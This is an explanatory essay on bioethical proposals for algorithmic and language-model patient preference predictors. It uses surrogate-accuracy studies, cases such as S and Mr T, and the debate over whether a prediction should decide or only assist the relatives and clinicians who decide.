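# How much should people decide, and how much should AI, when patients cannot decide for themselves?

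## How decisions are made for patients who cannot decide, and what prediction tools would add

A preference predictor is a computer program that estimates which medical treatment a patient would choose if they were not too ill to decide. Bioethicists have been proposing designs since 2007. The tools are still mostly proposals and early prototypes, and much of the debate is about how much of the decision should stay with people.

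*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes the kind of decision the predictor is meant to help with. S, a 26-year-old woman, has a cardiac arrest at home. An ambulance crew resuscitates her, but the lack of oxygen has severely injured her brain. After six months of hospital care and rehabilitation, she has barely recovered, and her doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state. Artificial nutrition and hydration keep her alive. The doctors can continue them, or withdraw them and let her die. S left no written instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

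When one option is clearly better on clinical grounds, doctors can default to it, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Often no option is clearly better, and the right choice then depends on how the patient would weigh a longer life against a better quality of life.

### Who decides, and by what standard

S is an incapacitated patient, which means she cannot at present understand, weigh or communicate a decision about her treatment. Her condition is extreme. People also lose capacity for a few days, through delirium, injury or a stroke, and then recover it. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, write that between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity when a key decision must be made, and they cite averages of 40% to 45% for psychiatric inpatients.

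*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* found that 52 of 195 people on acute medical wards could not consent. Thirty-eight of them were unconscious, unable to communicate, or too impaired to recall their own name or date of birth; a psychiatric assessment identified the other 14. Subtler cases are easy to miss, and Lepping, Stanly and Turner warn in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (2015) that clinicians probably overestimate their patients' capacity. Incapacity is also common near the end of life. *Nearly one-third of older adults need end-of-life decisions made but lack ability* (2010) reports that, among 3,746 adults aged 60 or over who died between 2000 and 2006, about 30% had needed a treatment decision but lacked the capacity to make it.

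People can write an advance directive, a statement of treatment wishes that takes effect if they lose the capacity to decide, but few do. The news report *1 in 3 surrogate decision-makers carries lasting emotional burden* (2011) cites 2010 estimates that 5% to 25% of the population have one, and Funer and Hempeler still describe uptake as low. Rid, Wesley and colleagues note in *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (2014) that many people who complete a directive use it only to name a relative who should decide. Directives that do contain instructions may be too vague to follow, or may not cover the situation that comes up.

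When a patient has no usable directive, clinicians turn to a surrogate, the person (usually a relative) who decides or speaks for the patient. For patients who haven't named a surrogate, most US states rank relatives in a fixed order (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). This ranking can determine who speaks for S, but not what she would have wanted.

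Surrogates are supposed to follow one of two standards. Substituted judgment means choosing what the patient would have chosen if able to decide. Best interests means choosing what serves the patient's overall good, with the patient's wishes as one consideration among several. Funer and Hempeler describe the usual order of priority, in which an instruction the patient gave comes first. If there is none, the surrogate reconstructs the patient's presumed choice from the patient's values, past decisions and remarks on related subjects. The surrogate turns to best interests only when nobody knows enough to do this, or when the patient never had capacity.

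S falls under substituted judgment, and so does a preference predictor, which is another way to reconstruct the choice the patient would presumably have made. A predictor would also have some use under the best interests standard. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) observe in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that satisfying someone's preferences is often taken as strong evidence of their well-being, or even as part of it.

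Some people do not accept that the patient's own choice should decide, and would also give weight to the family's well-being. Earp and colleagues leave that dispute open, but note that conflicts between the two may be rarer than they seem, because most people care how their treatment affects their relatives. Surrogates do not always apply the official standard. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

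### Two problems with relying on surrogates

Substituted judgment requires surrogates to predict what the patient would want, and they are often wrong. Researchers cannot ask an incapacitated patient for the correct answer, so they measure surrogates' accuracy using patients who still have capacity. They describe a hypothetical situation in which the patient could no longer decide, and ask the patient whether they would want a treatment such as a ventilator or cardiopulmonary resuscitation. The surrogate separately predicts the patient's answer. In one scenario, people imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma for months, breathing by machine and unlikely to wake, and said whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped.

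In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies of this design, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patient and surrogate, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's preference correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues reported that several studies had found doctors even less accurate than surrogates.

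Earp and colleagues describe surrogates' 68% accuracy as only slightly better than chance, which seems harsh, since random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. A more demanding comparison is with a rule that predicts the most popular answer for every patient, which is roughly where the idea of an algorithm came from. The 68% figure has held up reasonably well. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of its results between 64% and 75%. However, all these figures come from calm people answering questions about imagined illness. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they are grieving and have complicated medical facts to absorb.

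Making treatment decisions for others also distresses many surrogates. Wendler and Rid (2011), in *Systematic Review*, reviewed 40 studies with data on 2,854 surrogates, more than half of them relatives of the patient. In the 11 quantitative studies, at least a third of surrogates experienced a negative emotional burden from making these decisions, and the 29 qualitative studies reported it for many or most. The burden typically lasted months and sometimes years. Surrogates most often described stress, guilt over their decisions, and doubt about whether they had decided rightly. Nine of the 40 studies also reported benefits for a few surrogates, such as satisfaction at having supported the patient.

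It is hard to say how much of this comes from making the decisions. Wendler and Rid could not always separate the effect of deciding from grief or from uncertainty about the prognosis. Of the 40 papers, 32 used American data, and 18 of the studies either had a response rate below 50% or did not report one. But surrogates frequently said that knowing which treatment fitted the patient's preferences had made the experience easier. Wendler concluded from this, in *1 in 3 surrogate decision-makers carries lasting emotional burden*, that simply leaving decisions to the family may make things harder for them. It is a separate question whether a computer's estimate would count as "knowing" in the sense that brought those surrogates relief.

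### How a patient preference predictor works

The older of the two main designs is the patient preference predictor (PPP), an algorithm that infers a patient's likely treatment choice from survey data on similar people. Shalowitz and colleagues outlined it in 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler developed it into a formal proposal in 2014.

Researchers would start with a large voluntary survey, ideally of a random and representative sample of the population. Respondents would say which treatments they would want in a range of hypothetical medical situations. The simplest version would also ask for their age, gender and insurance status, and fuller versions would add questions about their health, general attitudes and relevant personal experiences. Statisticians would then work out which characteristics go with which choices, and how strongly. The resulting algorithm would use a new patient's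 characteristics and medical situation to estimate the probability that the patient would want a given treatment.

Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. Nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics. The clinician enters his circumstances and characteristics into a computer, which looks up the preferences of similar people in similar situations. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, Shalowitz and colleagues would regard that as strong evidence that he would refuse them too.

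Let *p* be the proportion of similar people who would want the treatment. The best single guess is "yes" if *p* is above one half and "no" if it is below, and the chance that the guess is right is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. This assumes that people's survey answers match what they would choose, and that the patient resembles the respondents in the ways that matter. In the pneumonia example, the guess is right nine times in ten. If similar people split evenly, the PPP's guess is no better than a coin toss. Better data make the guesses more accurate by dividing a population that disagrees into smaller groups whose members agree more.

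Even a very crude PPP can work. Shalowitz and colleagues had almost no data on how preferences vary between groups, so they used polls of the American public to build a rule that ignores the patient's characteristics. In one of these polls, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it if the chance is lower. In the scenarios where they could test it, the rule predicted patients' preferences about as accurately as surrogates did.

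A PPP needs only a few facts about the patient, and these are mostly in the hospital file already. But it will tend to misjudge anyone whose wishes are unusual for their group. For S, it might predict that most young women of similar background would not want tube feeding continued in her condition. It could not detect that S was an exception unless the survey questions happened to cover whatever made her one.

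### How a personalised predictor would work

Critics of the PPP objected that statistics about other people are the wrong basis for a decision about an individual patient. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised patient preference predictor (P4) in 2024. It would use a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next) adapted to the individual patient.

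Building a P4 begins with collecting material from or about the person. This could include emails, blog posts, social media posts, health records and, with permission, transcripts of conversations with doctors. People could also supply better material while they still have capacity, by answering questionnaires about hypothetical treatments or making a series of forced trade-offs designed to bring out values they might not be able to state. If a patient has left little behind, the model could use relatives' and friends' answers to questions about the patient's likely wishes. A P4 could also start from a model already trained on the kind of population data a PPP uses.

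Developers then fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model a little further on the personal material. They adjust the last few layers of its network so that the model keeps its general command of language while its output shifts towards the person's own views. They can give some sources more weight by training on them more times. Health questionnaires might get many passes, and a record of online purchases only a few.

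Someone then asks the model about the decision. Earp and colleagues want it to predict which treatment the patient would choose, how the patient would want the decision made (how closely the family should be involved, for instance), and how certain and how strong those preferences are. For S, they imagine a P4 that predicts, from her own writing and digital records, a high chance that she would want nutrition and hydration continued, even though most women like her would not. Both predictions are invented, but they show that her doctors could see a different answer depending on which tool is used.

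Language models have had some success at predicting people's film ratings and survey answers. Earp and colleagues infer by analogy that a suitable model could also predict medical preferences, though they concede that this is "no small leap". In 2026 they reported that their detailed prototype was still unfinished. By then, another team had built a related tool with somewhat different methods and promising first results.

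A P4 also needs far more from the patient than a PPP does, because it relies on a large body of personal text, some of it private. That text must also reveal something about the patient's medical choices, and many people who have written thousands of messages have never mentioned a treatment such as a feeding tube.

### Where people come in

Both tools need people to run them. People can take part at six points, from the first collection of data to the conversation with the family afterwards.

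1. Authorising the data. The few facts a PPP needs raise little difficulty, but somebody has to permit a P4 to read a patient's emails. Ideally the patient did so in advance. Otherwise Earp and colleagues list the options of asking the surrogate, using only public information, going ahead regardless, or doing without the tool, and they decline to choose between them. In the case of S, the people who would give permission are the ones already in dispute.

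2. Putting the question. A clinician has to describe the patient's condition and prognosis in a form that the tool can use, and doctors' language is often vague. To test their simple rule, Shalowitz and colleagues had to decide whether phrases such as "unlikely" to recover counted as good or bad news. With a language model the wording itself can change the answer. Earp and colleagues accept this, and call for systematic testing of prompts and training for the people who write them.

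3. Reading the answer. A probability of 70% means that three patients in ten with that result would have chosen otherwise, and a worried relative may not hear it that way. Language models add a difficulty of their own, because they produce confident prose whether or not the evidence behind it is good. Earp and colleagues would have a P4 state its degree of confidence and, better still, identify the statements or behaviour on which its prediction rests, so that relatives and clinicians could check them.

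4. Weighing it. Somebody has to set the prediction beside what the relatives remember and what the clinicians think. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler envisaged three degrees of influence for a PPP: an aid to discussion, a weak default that stands unless the surrogate objects, and a strong default that gives way only to compelling reasons for thinking that it conflicts with the patient's values.

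5. Deciding. In most proposals the surrogate and the clinicians still do this together. Shalowitz and colleagues also considered using the prediction in place of a surrogate, and letting people state in their advance directive which of the two they would prefer.

6. Answering for the decision. If doctors withdraw S's feeding tube, somebody must be able to explain why to whichever side of her family lost the argument, and to accept responsibility if the prediction was a bad one. Part of the appeal of these tools is that surrogates would no longer feel that they carry that responsibility alone.

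Human involvement can be heavy at one of these points and light at another. A patient might authorise the use of every piece of data in advance and ask that the prediction be followed without discussion. A family might keep full control of the decision but rely on a prediction that none of them knows how to interpret. The amount of human involvement a preference predictor needs therefore has to be decided separately at each of the six points. At each one, it also matters whether the involvement is meant to make the decision more accurate, to respect the patient, or to protect the people who have to live with the result.

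## The case for letting the prediction decide

Most designers of preference predictors want relatives and clinicians to weigh the prediction and then make the decision themselves. Hubbard and Greenblum (2020) go further in *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that for many incapacitated patients the tool should have "sole decision-making authority". This is a minority view in a sceptical literature. Refolo and colleagues reviewed 16 articles on AI-based predictors and found fewer arguments for the tools than against them. But Hubbard and Greenblum's view follows naturally from the usual explanation of why relatives decide for patients.

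### The autonomy algorithm

Hubbard and Greenblum have in mind the "autonomy algorithm" that Lamanna and Byrne proposed in *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?* (2018). It would learn mainly from decisions that patients actually made, as recorded in their health records, and also from social media, whereas a PPP would learn from surveys.

Lamanna and Byrne give the example of a patient who has lost the power of speech to brain cancer and might regain it through risky surgery. A machine learning program would examine the records of people who faced similar surgery but could still communicate a decision. It would relate their decisions to their age, marital status, ethnicity, earlier treatments, side effects and recorded wishes, then estimate the probability that the new patient would choose surgery. Social media could refine the estimate. If people who "like" the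 Death with Dignity National Center online tend to prefer comfort-focused care, a patient's own "like" would raise the estimated probability that she would prefer it too. Lamanna and Byrne concede that the scheme makes two strong assumptions, that the program can access a whole population's health records and that it can interpret them.

Supporters of letting the prediction decide expect more patients to get the care they would have wanted, surrogates to carry less of the emotional burden, and health systems to save money on tests and treatments that patients would have declined. They also like that doctors and relatives would not enter their own opinions about the right decision.

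Those opinions can still affect the prediction through the data. Lamanna and Byrne cite a study of localised prostate cancer in which the best predictor of a man's treatment was his doctor's specialty. Men who saw urologists were most likely to choose surgery, and men who saw radiation oncologists were most likely to choose radiotherapy. An algorithm trained on such records would predict surgery for a urologist's patient with high confidence. The prediction might well be right, but it would reflect the doctor's influence rather than the patient's values. There could also be a feedback loop. If people with little understanding of health information tend to choose an inferior treatment, the algorithm will predict that treatment for the next such patient, and doctors who follow the prediction will add another case to the pattern.

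Even a confident prediction that someone would choose a treatment does not show that they should, which is one reason Lamanna and Byrne call algorithms "decision aids, not dictates". They also believe that the process of making a decision is "humanizing and autonomy affirming", and that routinely deferring to an algorithm would therefore be dehumanising. This second reason seems strongest for patients who have capacity, whom Lamanna and Byrne also discuss. An incapacitated patient cannot go through that process, whether a person or an algorithm decides for them.

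### From better knowledge to authority

Hubbard and Greenblum's argument runs as follows.

1. The right decision for an incapacitated patient is the one the patient would have made (substituted judgment).
2. Relatives have the authority to decide mainly because they are best placed to meet that standard. They usually know the patient better than the hospital staff do, and they usually want to act on the patient's behalf.
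3. Authority should therefore go to whoever does best on two criteria: knowing what the patient would choose ("epistemic advantage"), and acting on the patient's preferences rather than their own ("fidelity").
4. A well-developed algorithm would probably do better than relatives on both.
5. Relatives and clinicians should therefore defer to the algorithm.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that this decision should be followed. Hubbard and Greenblum set aside the moral claim and hold that whichever person or program can answer the question most reliably should answer it.

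As evidence about knowledge, they first cite surrogates' poor accuracy in predicting what patients want. They add a study in which a program assessed people's personalities from their Facebook "likes". It needed 70 likes to be more accurate than a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. Personality is somewhat related to treatment preferences. In a study of men with prostate cancer, the more agreeable men were less inclined to want life support.

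This inference takes many steps, and the prediction gets weaker at each one. A program may rate a man's agreeableness more accurately than his wife does and still be worse than she is at predicting whether he would want a ventilator, because she can draw on much more than his agreeableness. Hubbard and Greenblum themselves call the extension to medical preferences speculative.

On fidelity, Hubbard and Greenblum point out that many surrogates misunderstand the patient's condition, are anxious or depressed, or confuse their own preferences with the patient's. Software doesn't have these problems. But Hubbard and Greenblum worry that a for-profit developer could skew the algorithm towards expensive treatments, so they want regulators to oversee development and an independent board to audit the tool for bias.

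If a tool really were more accurate than surrogates, the case for letting its prediction stand would be stronger than it first appears. Suppose a tool is right 75% of the time (an invented figure), surrogates are right 68% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, they will disagree in 41 of every 100 cases, with the tool right in 24 of those and the surrogate in 17. If the surrogate overrides the tool every time they disagree, most of the overrides will be wrong, and overall accuracy will fall back to 68%. Overrides improve accuracy only if somebody can identify the disagreements in which the surrogate is probably right.

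A husband may remember his wife saying, a month before her stroke, exactly what she would want. Hubbard and Greenblum allow for this in a footnote, where they would require families who disagree with the algorithm to provide evidence for their view. They also want a gradual transition, in which the tool at first only contributes to decisions that relatives help make. With these qualifications, "sole authority" looks rather like the strong default that Rid and Wendler considered for the PPP, which could be overridden only for compelling reasons.

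### Whether authority comes only from knowledge

Hubbard and Greenblum limit their proposal to adults who once had capacity, have left enough data for the tool to use, have no advance directive specifying their treatment preferences, and have not appointed a decision-maker through a medical power of attorney. They would also let patients opt out.

The exception for appointed decision-makers is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Chosen surrogates predict a patient's wishes no more accurately than next of kin do, so if authority belonged to whoever predicted best, the tool should replace them too. The obvious reason to exempt them is that the patient chose them, and people are entitled to choose who decides for them even if that person will make more mistakes. But then authority can come from the patient's wishes about who decides, as well as from knowledge of what the patient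 would want. Many people who never signed a form may also have wanted a particular person to decide for them.

Hubbard and Greenblum consider one rival source of authority, the family's special relationship with the patient, which the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended in 1989. They reply that following the patient's preferences matters more. They add that if protecting family relationships justified setting the algorithm aside, it would also justify setting aside the choices patients make for themselves, which is absurd.

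This reply depends on a prediction having the same standing as a choice. Relatives who force an operation on someone who has refused it override that person's decision, but if the patient never decided and would only probably have refused, there is no decision to override. The relatives may still be wrong to go ahead, but showing that takes a separate argument.

### Patients with nobody to speak for them

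Letting the prediction decide takes no authority from relatives if the patient is unrepresented, meaning incapacitated with no available surrogate and no usable advance directive. *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (Sharadin, 2019) discusses the case of Mr T, an 88-year-old black man whose throat cancer has spread to his brain. He is a widower with no children, other family or friends. He cannot swallow or speak, and the tumour may soon block his airway. Without a feeding tube and a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the windpipe) he will probably die within weeks, and his doctors expect him to die within six months even with them. One of the doctors has read that black patients tend to prefer more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether they should conclude that Mr T would want the procedures.

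Sharadin argues that advance directives and surrogates have moral standing because they are ways of finding out what the patient would have decided. A PPP is another way of finding out, so it should have the same standing. Hubbard and Greenblum reason similarly, but Mr T has no relative whose judgment could conflict with the prediction, and whoever decides for him will be a stranger. A statistic about similar patients would be weak evidence compared with a daughter's memories, but it may be the only evidence of his wishes that anyone has.

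The tool also has a lower standard to meet when a patient has no surrogate. Earp and colleagues argued in 2026 that for these patients, a P4 merely as accurate as a typical surrogate could be a major improvement. They quote a stricter requirement from Biller-Andorno and colleagues, that a tool used to question surrogates or settle disputes among them should "demonstrably exceed" the surrogates' performance. By these standards, a tool might be accurate enough to guide Mr T's doctors but not to settle the argument between S's husband and her parents.

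Isolated patients may also be the hardest to predict. Nobody can tell Mr T's doctors what he cared about or show them his letters. If he has left few digital records, he will not meet Hubbard and Greenblum's condition that the tool must have enough data. A PPP would then have to rely on facts such as his age, race and religion, and he has no relative who could notice if it got his wishes wrong.

Sharadin also doubts that there is one correct PPP to consult. Some information would improve the predictions but arguably has no place in them. Suppose victims of long-term domestic abuse were much less likely to want palliative care because they had come to believe that they deserved to suffer. An accurate model would treat a history of abuse as evidence that a patient doesn't want palliative care. A preference for American football over basketball might also predict end-of-life choices, but few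 people would want it to affect whether they live or die. Reasonable people will disagree about which facts to include and how much weight to give ethnicity compared with religion. If accuracy were the only aim, statisticians could settle most of the weighting by seeing which model predicts best, but that test can't determine which facts are morally acceptable to use.

A hospital could therefore have two defensible models that give opposite answers about Mr T. Sharadin suggests giving them equal weight and treating each answer as independent evidence. This would be risky if both models came from the same survey, because they would share its errors and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed. Somebody also has to decide which models are reasonable enough to count. People would still make moral judgments about Mr T's care, but mostly before he arrived at the hospital.

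### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, would deny that following the tool respects Mr T's autonomy, even if the tool were right about him. *Ethical consideration of the limitation of substitute judgement and AI preference predictors* (Huang and Cong, 2025) recounts Annoni's example of a doctor who deceives a patient into taking a placebo. The placebo has the effect the patient wants, but the doctor has not respected the patient's autonomy. Annoni concludes that giving people the treatment they prefer is not the same as respecting their autonomy, and that extending a person's agency to decisions they did not make causes problems for ordinary medical practice. He still sees good reasons to develop a P4, such as honouring the patient's unique identity and easing the burden on surrogates.

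Huang and Cong draw on Buchanan and Brock's distinction between two reasons to value autonomy. Letting people decide is useful because they are generally the best judges of their own interests, and there is also value in making the decision oneself. A good prediction could provide some of the practical benefit, but it cannot give an incapacitated patient the experience of deciding.

In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply that they never equated respect for autonomy with satisfying preferences. In their view, the deception in the placebo case is wrong because it undermines a choice that the patient had the capacity to make. Nobody can ask an incapacitated patient, but others can respect the patient's former autonomy by acting on the values and preferences the patient held while still able to decide. They think of respect for autonomy as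 a spectrum. Following a patient's present choice respects it most, but following the patient's inferred values still respects it more than relying only on other people's view of the patient's best interests.

They also argue that Annoni's standard is too strict for ordinary medicine, because under it advance directives, broad consent to the use of tissue samples in research, and emergency treatment of unconscious patients would all violate autonomy.

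The reply deals with the placebo, but the other examples help less. People who write a directive or agree to donate tissue have done something that others can honour, even if it does not cover every detail, whereas a patient whose wishes a program infers from old emails has not. *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making* makes the same distinction, saying that predictions reconstruct "probabilities, not authorship". Emergency treatment involves no prior act by the patient, but doctors can justify it by the patient's interests without mentioning autonomy. Acting on an accurate prediction therefore plausibly shows some respect for the person, but it is much less plausible that it shows the same respect as following their instructions.

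But Annoni's objection does not favour relatives over the tool. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, point out that if autonomy means making one's own decisions, surrogates cannot provide it either. If it means having decisions that fit one's preferences, better predictions could serve it. Hubbard and Greenblum say that their argument does not depend on the moral basis of substituted judgment, and they are right about the choice between tool and relatives. But when they weigh the tool against the value of family relationships, they count the gain in the patient's autonomy in the tool's favour. If the gain is really some relief for the surrogates, it is a poor reason to overrule those who would rather decide.

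There is also some doubt about what the tool should predict. In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Schwan, that it should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, rather than simply the choice the patient would have made. Their example is a patient who would have refused an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles. This is sensible, but it changes the first premise of Hubbard and Greenblum's argument and makes accuracy harder to measure. Records of past choices cannot by themselves show which refusals came from fear and which from conviction, so a person has to make that judgment.

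The argument supports a narrower role for the prediction than sole authority. If a tool proves more accurate than relatives, those with no specific evidence of the patient's wishes cannot justify overruling it by saying that they know the patient best. They would need another reason, such as that the patient wanted them to decide. Nobody has such a reason in Mr T's case, and his doctors should give considerable weight to even a moderately accurate prediction. S's husband and parents would each have to say what they know about her that the tool has missed. To justify taking the decision away from them altogether, the tool's supporters would have to show either that S would have accepted this or that relatives who review a prediction usually make the decision worse.

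## The case for a tool that assists, and the objection that human involvement cancels its value

Most designers of preference predictors don't have to meet that standard, because they propose a tool whose output is one input to a decision that people still make and answer for. S's husband and parents would keep whatever authority they have now, with some extra evidence to consider. The objection is that people who predict patients' wishes badly may also use a prediction badly, so leaving them in charge could waste whatever the tool adds.

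### Evidence for a shared decision

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Use of a patient preference predictor to help make medical decisions*, propose the PPP as an adjunct to shared decision-making, in which clinicians and surrogates take joint responsibility for choosing a treatment. They think shared decision-making has important advantages, but it gives nobody a way to find out which treatment the patient would have preferred. S's doctors can explain to her husband what a persistent vegetative state is and how tube feeding works, but he still has to guess what she would want. Rid and Wendler expect that adding a PPP would help more patients receive treatment that fits their preferences and values, and they think surrogates might find the decision less stressful.

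In 2024 Earp and colleagues noted that some versions of the PPP proposal might replace key parts of surrogate decision-making, and they chose to have the P4 supplement it instead. The role Earp and colleagues described in 2026 is fairly narrow. The P4 supplies information about the preferences and values that the patient probably held when last able to decide. If the patient is known to have wanted the tool, the default would be to use it. Otherwise relatives could decline to look at the output. Those who did look would receive counselling on how the tool works, and hospital policies would keep relatives and the care team responsible for the decision.

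Starting with a tool that assists is practical because it fits existing law in most places and suits patients who want their relatives involved. It also demands less of the technology. The tool only has to contribute something that the people deciding do not already know, whereas a tool that made the decision would have to be trustworthy by itself. A P4 no more accurate than S's husband could still be useful if it drew on letters he had never seen.

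### Riddle's dilemma

Riddle (2024), in *Social Coercion, Patient Preferences, and AI-Substituted Judgments*, objects that the P4 cannot keep its value in this role. According to Earp and colleagues, whose proposal he was criticising, Riddle argues that the P4 is attractive as a largely automated process because it might avoid some human mistakes, such as panicking under stress and reasoning badly. To avoid those mistakes, he argues, a hospital must in effect remove clinicians from the decision, but this would do another kind of harm because clinicians have distinct abilities and contributions to make.

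Anyone who wants the advantages of both the tool and the clinicians faces a dilemma. If a frightened doctor can overrule the prediction, her fear can still determine what happens to the patient, but if she can't, her knowledge goes unused. Hubbard and Greenblum would accept something close to the second outcome, since they think people should defer to a good enough algorithm. Rid and Wendler, like the P4's designers, want to avoid both outcomes.

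A more accurate predictor would not make doctors' work in these decisions unnecessary, because most of it is not predicting what the patient would choose. Doctors judge how likely a patient is to wake from a coma. They may notice that a daughter is describing her father as he was twenty years ago. They also have to explain the decision to the family afterwards.

The same dilemma arises for relatives. They are often under more strain than the doctors, but they are also the most likely to know something specific about the patient.

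### The reply, and what it has to show

Earp, van Veenendaal, Porsdam Mann and Savulescu replied in a 2025 chapter, *Digital psychological twins in medicine*, that Riddle had posed a false dichotomy, and Earp and colleagues repeat the reply in their 2026 paper. They accept that involving clinicians might lose some of the benefits of a fully automated system, but argue that a tool that assists clinicians could still add enough value to be worth pursuing. They say the key is to find an "appropriate equilibrium" between human involvement and automation, which they expect to be a significant challenge but not insurmountable in principle.

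Some notation helps to show what is in dispute. Let *B* be the benefit the tool would bring if everyone simply followed it, and *H* the harm done by removing people from the decision. Let *L* be the part of *B* that disappears when people review the prediction, *G* any further benefit that arises only because people take part, and *C* the cost of building and running the tool. Then:

- full automation is worth having if *B* − *H* > *C*;
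- an adjunct is worth having if *B* − *L* + *G* > *C*;
- an adjunct is better than full automation if *H* + *G* > *L*.

As his opponents describe it, Riddle's objection is that *H* is large and *L* is nearly as large as *B*, so neither arrangement works. To reply, they need only claim that *L* can be much smaller than *B*. That limited claim is surely right, since it would be strange if a prediction lost all its advantages once a doctor looked at it.

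Whether "enough" value remains also depends on what the P4 would require. Ballantyne and Style, two of its critics, list data security and governance, regulation, clinical training, and the time people would spend helping to create a digital model of themselves. Human review reduces none of these requirements, and it adds staff time. Another critic, Mertes, compares advance directives to a simple hammer that would do the job more efficiently. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of effort to promote directives have had limited success, that each use of a P4 could be fairly cheap once the system existed, and that researchers are developing the technology for simulating individuals anyway. But they do not estimate whether the benefits would outweigh the burdens, and say they would welcome a formal cost–benefit analysis.

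Without one, nobody can put figures into these inequalities. We can still ask how much of each claimed benefit would remain once people reviewed the prediction.

### Which benefits survive human review

Involving people most obviously slows the decision. A PPP could give a probability almost at once, while a family meeting may take days to arrange. Earp and colleagues also list faster predictions among the P4's possible advantages, but a P4 is fast only once somebody has built it for the patient. In 2024 they suggested using a PPP when there is no time to build a P4. Once the family meets, a prediction might shorten the discussion by giving it a starting point, or prolong it by contradicting somebody's view.

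The time lost to human review often matters little. S's doctors had six months, and in a sudden emergency doctors treat first and ask about wishes later. Speed matters most between these extremes, for example when a patient in intensive care will need a tracheostomy within days and the doctors cannot reach a relative. In that case the reviewers are already at the bedside, so most of the time saved would remain after their review.

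Freedom from panic, the benefit at the centre of Riddle's argument, is harder to assess because stress can affect a decision at more than one point. A prediction computed from survey answers or old emails does not depend on how anyone feels at the time. But a clinician still has to describe the patient's condition to the tool, and an exhausted clinician may describe it wrongly. Fully automating the decision would not remove this error, so *B* is smaller than the dilemma assumes. After seeing the prediction, a distressed son may reject it because he cannot bear what it implies, or accept it to avoid thinking any further.

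How much of the benefit remains therefore depends on what a reviewer needs in order to override the tool. If a strong feeling that the prediction is wrong is enough, panic affects the decision again. More of the benefit should remain if the reviewer has to give a reason specific to the patient, because a panicking person may struggle to produce one and a colleague can check it. This is only a plausible guess, and it needs testing against evidence on how people review machine predictions.

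A predictor might also make decisions more consistent, so that similar patients do not get different treatment because different doctors were on duty. Human review brings back some variation, but some of it is welcome. If one of two otherwise similar patients told his son that he would put up with anything to live until his grandchild was born, the two decisions ought to differ. Review can also catch a consistent mistake, such as a PPP that misjudges every member of a small religious group. The variation worth removing comes from the reviewers' own temperaments and opinions. Starting from the same prediction can reduce it, but only if reviewers stay close to that prediction unless they have a particular reason to depart from it.

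Language models may not be very consistent to begin with, because their answers can change with the wording of the question. In a commentary discussed by Earp and colleagues, Starke and Jox observe that these models sometimes take mutually exclusive positions. If two doctors ask about the same patient in different words and get different predictions, the inconsistency arose before any human reviewed the answers.

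Human involvement takes away almost none of the benefit of wider evidence, because a letter is just as informative after a doctor has read it. Earp and colleagues point out that a P4 could analyse far more material than any relative could remember, including material from recent weeks, when relatives may not have been in touch with the patient. An advance directive, by comparison, may be many years old.

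People can also make this evidence more useful by checking it. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that supports its prediction with a 1990 email from the patient, John, to a friend whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke. John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. They consider the email a relevant but not decisive reason, and want people to weigh it against everything else they know about John. His wife, for example, might remember that he later changed his mind. But if the doctors and relatives see only a percentage, they have no evidence to check with her.

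If a P4 has been built partly from relatives' answers, relatives who treat its prediction as independent support for their view are counting their own opinion twice. Reviewers need to know what went into a prediction to judge how much it adds to what they already believe.

If the tool decided alone, surrogates would have no responsibility to share, which some would welcome and others would resent. If it only assisted them, it could relieve them of sole responsibility and reassure them that the choice did not rest entirely on their own memory. Earp and colleagues also describe an adult child who has always deferred to an authoritarian parent and must now decide for that parent. They think a P4 could help the child accept the new role.

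But Earp and colleagues also insist that people remain responsible for the decision, which is in slight tension with the promise to relieve surrogates' burden. That tension is smaller if surrogates feel better because they have better evidence, which surrogates in Wendler and Rid's review said had helped them, than if they feel better because they believe the computer decided. The burden may even grow when the prediction contradicts the surrogate. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts could be stressful and call for careful testing.

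A prediction that contradicts a daughter's view can still be useful. She has to explain why she disagrees, and in doing so she may realise that money, or her own wish not to lose her father, has been influencing her. Earp and colleagues count this among the tool's possible benefits. In the notation above, it belongs to *G*, because a tool that decided alone would never prompt her to explain her disagreement.

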